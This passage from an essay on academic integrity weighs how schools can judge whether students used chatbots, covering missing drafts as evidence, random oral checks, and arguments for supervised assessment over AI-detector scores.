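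The value of the other evidence depends on how honest people behave. If 80% of honest students but only 5% of chatbot users can produce convincing drafts, as in the earlier example, missing drafts raise the probability of chatbot use from 80% to 95%. If half of the honest students never keep drafts, the probability rises only to 88%, still below the bar. Missing drafts are therefore weak evidence unless the school told everyone in advance to keep them. Some honest students will also explain their own essay badly when questioned under pressure. To learn how often that happens, a school could question a few volunteers about work they wrote under supervision. The examiner should not know the score in advance.

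Corroboration protects honest students well, but it doesn't help catch evaders if an inquiry can start only with a flag. Random selection would help catch them. If a teacher discusses a randomly chosen tenth of all essays with the students who submitted them, a student who used a chatbot for ten essays has a 65% chance of being asked about at least one. Paraphrasing doesn't reduce that chance, and an invitation carries no suspicion when everyone knows that the selection is random. These conversations take staff time, which a large course may not have.

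### No scores for individuals

Ardito, who opposes detectors in universities, argues that even an accurate one is useless once a course allows some use of AI. Ardito notes that mathematics teachers don't use software to check homework for calculator use. They test the skills that matter without calculators and let students use them elsewhere. For essays, the equivalent is supervised writing, oral exams and scheduled discussions with a tutor as the work develops. *Does It Appear Less AI-Generated?* (2026) also favours assessing drafts, revision logs and oral defences over a single score. For consequential decisions that do involve detectors, it would require vendors to publish independently audited error rates first.

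This position best answers the objection about evaders, because a humanizer is useless in a supervised exam or an oral defence. It is weaker for work done at home. Ardito opposes software that records how a student writes, arguing that it amounts to surveillance, damages trust and may soon be fooled by AI imitations. Without such records or a detector, a teacher who suspects a take-home essay has only her own judgment, and Ardito cites studies showing that people overestimate their ability to recognise machine text. A school that bans detector scores therefore also needs to stop teachers from accusing students because an essay "sounds like ChatGPT".

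Editors and employers can't supervise strangers who send them writing, but before signing a contract they can ask the writer for drafts or a short conversation. This affects few people, and both sides have a reason to cooperate at that point.
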